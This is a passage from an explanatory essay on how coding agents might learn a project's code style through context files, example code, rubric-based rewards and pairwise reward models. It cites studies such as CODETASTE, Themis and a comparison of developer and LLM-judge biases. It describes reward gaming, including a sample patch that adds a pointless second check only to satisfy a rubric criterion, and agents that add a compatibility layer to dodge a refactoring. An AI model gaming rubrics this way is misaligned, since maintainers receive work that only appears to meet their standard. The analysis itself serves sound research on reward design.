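None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real one. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even an effect of 30 percentage points.

Khatri also examined patches that had nearly passed. In one task, the agent needed to renew a login token in advance, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri attributes this to a poor design choice, not to a missing fact that a context file could have supplied. By contrast, one repository's context file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt with that file in its prompt and 3.7 times without it. This result comes from only a handful of tasks,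 but it fits the finding about uv that agents act on specific instructions.

In both studies, a task counted as a success if the agent's patch passed the tests. Versions A and B pass the same tests, so an agent could have removed every needless helper without improving its score. The studies therefore did not measure taste, and their results are not evidence that context files fail to convey it.

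Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend context files for a project's non-standard coding practices. This is reasonable given the evidence that agents follow instructions, but that evidence mostly concerns the use of particular tools. An agent can easily tell whether it has used uv, but deciding whether a helper is needless takes judgment. Mokhova and colleagues found that some models endorse a description of good code and then choose programs that go against it, which is a reason to doubt that agents would follow both kinds of instruction equally well.

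### Written rules or example code

An example can convey preferences that the maintainers didn't think to write down. From A and B, an agent could learn that they prefer `not basket.items` to `len(basket.items) == 0`, which the instruction about helpers doesn't mention. But it could also conclude that they object only to `len`, and keep writing needless helpers that don't use it. A label such as "rejected because the helper adds nothing to read" would rule out that interpretation.

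Khatri suggests that prompting with examples may be more worth the effort than writing a general context file, but did not test this. Gloaguen and colleagues did not compare written style rules with example code either. Yoshida and colleagues' experiment with reviewers' comments comes closest to making this comparison, but their rubric also contained examples.

The shop's maintainers could run the comparison themselves by giving an agent the same 100 tasks four times: with no guidance, with the instruction alone, with the two versions of `checkout` alone, and with both together. A maintainer who didn't know which guidance the agent had received would then count the needless helpers in each patch and the places where a helper was missing. Without the second count, an agent that never wrote helpers would get a perfect score.

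### Choosing a refactoring and carrying it out

An agent that understands the instruction still has to notice where it applies. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the difficulty lies in choosing what to improve. It used 100 large refactorings by human developers from 87 open-source repositories, which changed an average of about 92 files and 2,600 lines each.

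Each agent started from the code as it was before the refactoring. Depending on the version of the task, it received either a detailed description of what to do, averaging 1,921 characters, or only an area to improve, averaging 38. For the shop, the detailed description might begin "Delete `is_empty` and test the list directly wherever the code uses it", while the short one might be "Simplify the checkout code".

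To score the results, the researchers had a model write rules that search code for patterns, much as a linter does. Some rules look for code that the human developers removed, and others for code that they introduced. A rule about removed code might search for uses of `is_empty`, and a patch would satisfy it only if none remained. The alignment score is

alignment = T × (rules satisfied / all rules)

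where T is 1 if the project's tests still work about as well as before, and 0 otherwise. A patch that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 75 per cent if T is 1, and zero if it has broken the tests.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, did best:

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| Follow the detailed description | 69.6% |
| Improve the area | 7.9% |
| Write a plan, then improve the area | 15.1% |
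| Write several plans, then follow the one closest to the human refactoring | 20.6% |

In the last row, another model read the detailed description and chose the closest plan. GPT-5.2 could therefore carry out most of a refactoring once it knew what to do, but it rarely chose the same one as the developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.1 per cent with the detailed description, 10.7 per cent with one plan and 10.1 per cent with a choice of plans, so offering more plans doesn't always help.

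Some agents fixed a misspelled class name but neglected the surrounding code. Others avoided updating hundreds of import statements by adding a layer that kept the old ones working. Adding that layer is a clear failure of taste, because such a refactoring is usually meant to remove the old arrangement.

The low scores could also reflect how little the instructions specified. An experienced programmer told only to simplify the checkout code might also choose a different improvement from the original developers. Thillen and colleagues do not know how well people would score, so 7.9 per cent does not measure how often the agent chose badly. Maintainers would have to compare its refactorings with the originals to determine that.

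A context-file instruction like the one about helpers falls between these two kinds of description, because it states the standard but not where it applies. The detailed kind came from the finished refactoring and specified most of the answer, while the short kind contained no standard.

The scores for plans suggest that a maintainer at the shop could ask an agent for three short plans and pick one before the agent edits any code. She wouldn't have to state her standard in advance, and a plan takes much less time to read than a patch covering 92 files.

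### A rubric as the reward

To train an agent with a rubric, a developer can have it attempt each task several times and have another model, the grader, score the patches. Training then makes the agent more likely to produce patches like the ones that scored above average. The usual score, as in Gerek and colleagues' study, is the weight of the criteria that the patch meets divided by the total weight. A rubric for the checkout task might give these results, where 1 means that the patch meets the criterion:

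| Criterion | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an empty basket | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Edits only the checkout file | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds no helper that the code uses only once | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the project's naming conventions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Version A scores 6/8, or 0.75, and version B scores 1. Training on these two patches would make B more likely, although both get the same test results.

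But an agent can also get full marks with this:

```python
def checkout(basket):
    if is_empty(basket.items):
        raise EmptyBasket()
    if not is_empty(basket.items):
        charge(basket)
```

The second check is pointless because the function stops earlier if the basket is empty. But the code now uses `is_empty` twice, so it meets the criterion about helpers. The maintainers could close this loophole by changing the wording to "adds no needless helper", but the grader would then have to decide which helpers are needless, and its taste might differ from theirs.

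In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) used this kind of score to choose between finished patches. An agent explored each repository and wrote a rubric with criteria weighted from 1 to 3. One group of criteria covered whether the edits were small and local. For each of 500 tasks, the open model Qwen3-Coder wrote 16 patches, and the researchers picked the one with the highest rubric score. The chosen patches solved 54.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with 39.6 per cent for a random choice.

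Once again, "solved" meant passing tests, but the researchers also looked at patches that passed and still scored below 0.7. GPT-5 reviewed the criteria these patches failed. It classed 54 per cent as useful objections, such as that the patch had missed the underlying cause of a bug, and 46 per cent as poor, often because they demanded one particular fix. The human developers' own patches also lost points on the criteria about small, local edits, because the rubrics sometimes specified too narrowly where a change should go. An agent trained on such a rubric could learn to avoid edits that the maintainers would have welcomed.

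Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used rubrics in training to select examples for the agent to imitate, not as a direct reward. In one version of their method, the agent proposed five possible next actions at each step. A grader scored each action from 0 to 4 on each of four rubrics, and the agent carried out the action with the highest average score. The researchers kept only attempts that ended with a patch that passed the tests, and trained the agent on 500 of them.

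They compared this with training on successful attempts that no rubric had filtered:

| Measure | Tests alone | Tests and rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified | 36.6% | 42.6% |
| Attempts containing an avoidable error | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| Average number of steps | 35.2 | 32.0 |

Before training, the agent solved 28 per cent of the tasks. With rubrics, the trained agent solved 30 more of the 500 tasks than without them. Some of this gain may not be due to the rubrics, because the grader could see the correct patch while choosing between actions, and the comparison method used no grader.

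The four rubrics cover whether the agent follows a recommended workflow, gathers useful information, plans well and avoids errors. None covers the quality of the finished code. The result is still relevant to taste, because tests on a finished patch don't reveal needless helpers or errors that the agent made and then corrected. Written criteria helped to reduce such errors, so a criterion about needless helpers might also work, but Huang and colleagues did not try one.

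### A reward model trained on pairs

Maintainers who can't put their objection to helpers into words can still choose between two versions, A and B. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference between the versions' scores into a probability. If A scores 0.4 and B scores 1.2, the probability that a reviewer prefers B is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69 per cent.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the version the reviewer chose. The penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if she chose B, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if she chose A. An unexpected choice therefore changes the model more than an expected one.

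With enough varied pairs, the model could learn to score `is_empty` low and the comma function high without anyone defining "needless". It could also learn preferences that the maintainers have never noticed, which written criteria would leave out. But B has no helper and is also shorter than A. If reviewers chose the shorter version in most pairs, a model that favours short code would predict their choices well. An agent trained on that model's scores might then cram several steps into one unreadable line.

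*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained reward models on a much larger scale, using more than 350,000 pairs of code samples, many from changes that open-source projects had merged. The pairs cover five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. The paper also tested existing reward models and found that most were poor at judging anything except correctness.

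Paul and colleagues' own models take the criterion as text along with the code, so a developer can ask for a score on readability alone. They report that this helps one model learn several criteria with little interference between them. The approach already combines written descriptions with examples, since people name the criterion and the model learns from example pairs how to apply it.

However, "readability and maintainability" is much broader than one project's view of helpers. Programmers who agree with Robert Martin split functions to make code readable, while those who agree with John Ousterhout combine them for the same reason. Suppose projects prefer the version with a small helper in 60 per cent of relevant pairs. If the model can't distinguish the projects, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that version an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, in every project. That would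 be wrong for the shop, so its maintainers would need to add their own pairs or state a narrower criterion. Paul and colleagues tested their models on criteria absent from training, which is closer to the shop's situation than a test on familiar criteria.

### How models and developers weigh the same code

Developers often use a language model to grade code against a rubric because people are slow and expensive. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared how 13 models and human developers chose between two AI-written answers. The models included general-purpose systems such as GPT-5, models trained as judges, and two reward models.

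Many judges chose differently when the answers were in the opposite order, so the researchers also calculated accuracy using only the pairs where a judge was consistent. As a benchmark, they asked other people to judge 30 examples of each kind and compared the majority's choice with the developer's.

| Setting | Best model's agreement with developers | Other people's agreement with developers |
|---|---|---|
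| Completing code in an editor | 68% | 83% |
| Editing code on request | 56% | 67% |
| Answering in a chat | 67% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. On edits, the best model did barely better than that, though other people agreed with the developer only two-thirds of the time. The two columns use different samples, and 30 examples is few, so the gaps between models and people are only rough estimates. The models trained as judges were not reliably better than the general-purpose ones.

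To find out why the choices differed, the researchers listed qualities on which two answers might differ, such as clarity and error handling. A model marked which answer in each pair had more of each quality. They then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each quality affected the choices, separately for the developers and for each judge.

Suppose the weight on clarity is 0.8 for developers and 0.2 for a judge. If two answers differ only in clarity and the regression has no other bias, the odds that developers choose the clearer one are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. For the judge, they are e^0.2, or about 1.2 to 1. The judge also prefers clearer code, but so weakly that almost any other difference can outweigh it.

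Mittal and colleagues found significant differences between models and developers on eight qualities. When judging completions, models gave too little weight to clarity and too much to whether the code's logic fitted its purpose. In chats, their judgments favored longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. An agent trained on such judgments would probably learn to write longer explanations than developers want.

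The researchers asked these judges which answer was better overall, without giving them a project's criteria. A narrow question, such as whether the code uses a new helper only once, gives a grader less room to apply its own priorities. The results therefore count more against asking a model which code is better than against using one to apply a precise rubric. They still matter for a criterion like "adds no needless helper", because the grader has to weigh the extra function against any clarity it adds.

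### Correcting the standard, and combining the routes

The four routes fail in different ways:

| Route | What the maintainers supply | How it might fail | How they can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | One sentence | The agent misjudges which helpers are needless | Edit the sentence |
| Example code | A rejected and an accepted version | The agent copies an incidental feature | Add a contrasting pair or a reason |
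| Rubric as reward | Criteria and weights | The agent meets the wording but defeats its purpose | Edit the criterion and retrain the agent |
| Reward model | Many choices between pairs | The model favours something that merely accompanied good code | Collect more choices, then retrain both the reward model and the agent |

A rubric is easier to dispute than a reward model's score, just as a written rule is easier to dispute than a colleague's unexplained verdict. It is also easier to change. If the maintainers decide they no longer mind helpers that are used only once, they can delete that line of the rubric before the next round of training. If a reward model had learned the old preference from 800 choices, 600 of them against the helper, they would need another 400 choices in favour of it just to make the totals equal. They could instead remove the old choices from the data, but they would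 have to work out which ones were made because of the helper, and the reviewers may not have recorded their reasons.

Unlike a rubric, a reward model can penalise faults nobody thought to list. The patch with the pointless second check gets full marks under the rubric, but a reward model trained on reviewers' choices would probably give it a low score, because reviewers tend to dislike redundant code. The maintainers can find this loophole by looking at the patches on which the two scores differ most, and then add a criterion to close it. The same comparison can expose faults in the reward model, such as a high score for a cramped one-line function that breaks the rubric's readability rule.

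A developer could then use tests to reject broken patches, the rubric to enforce what the maintainers have stated, and the reward model to rank the remaining patches. Some evidence supports parts of this arrangement. Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining rubric scores with agent-written tests led to better patch selection than using either alone. Huang and colleagues got better results from tests and rubrics together than from tests alone, and Paul and colleagues combined written criteria with learned preferences.

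These experiments measured success by tests or by agreement with collected preferences. None trained an agent on both a project's rubric and its reviewers' choices and then tested whether the maintainers preferred its code. A proper trial would compare agents trained with the rubric, with the reward model and with both, and the maintainers would review the patches without knowing which agent wrote them. The trial would also need to keep their verdicts out of the training data, since an agent trained on both scores could learn to satisfy both with patches the maintainers still dislike.
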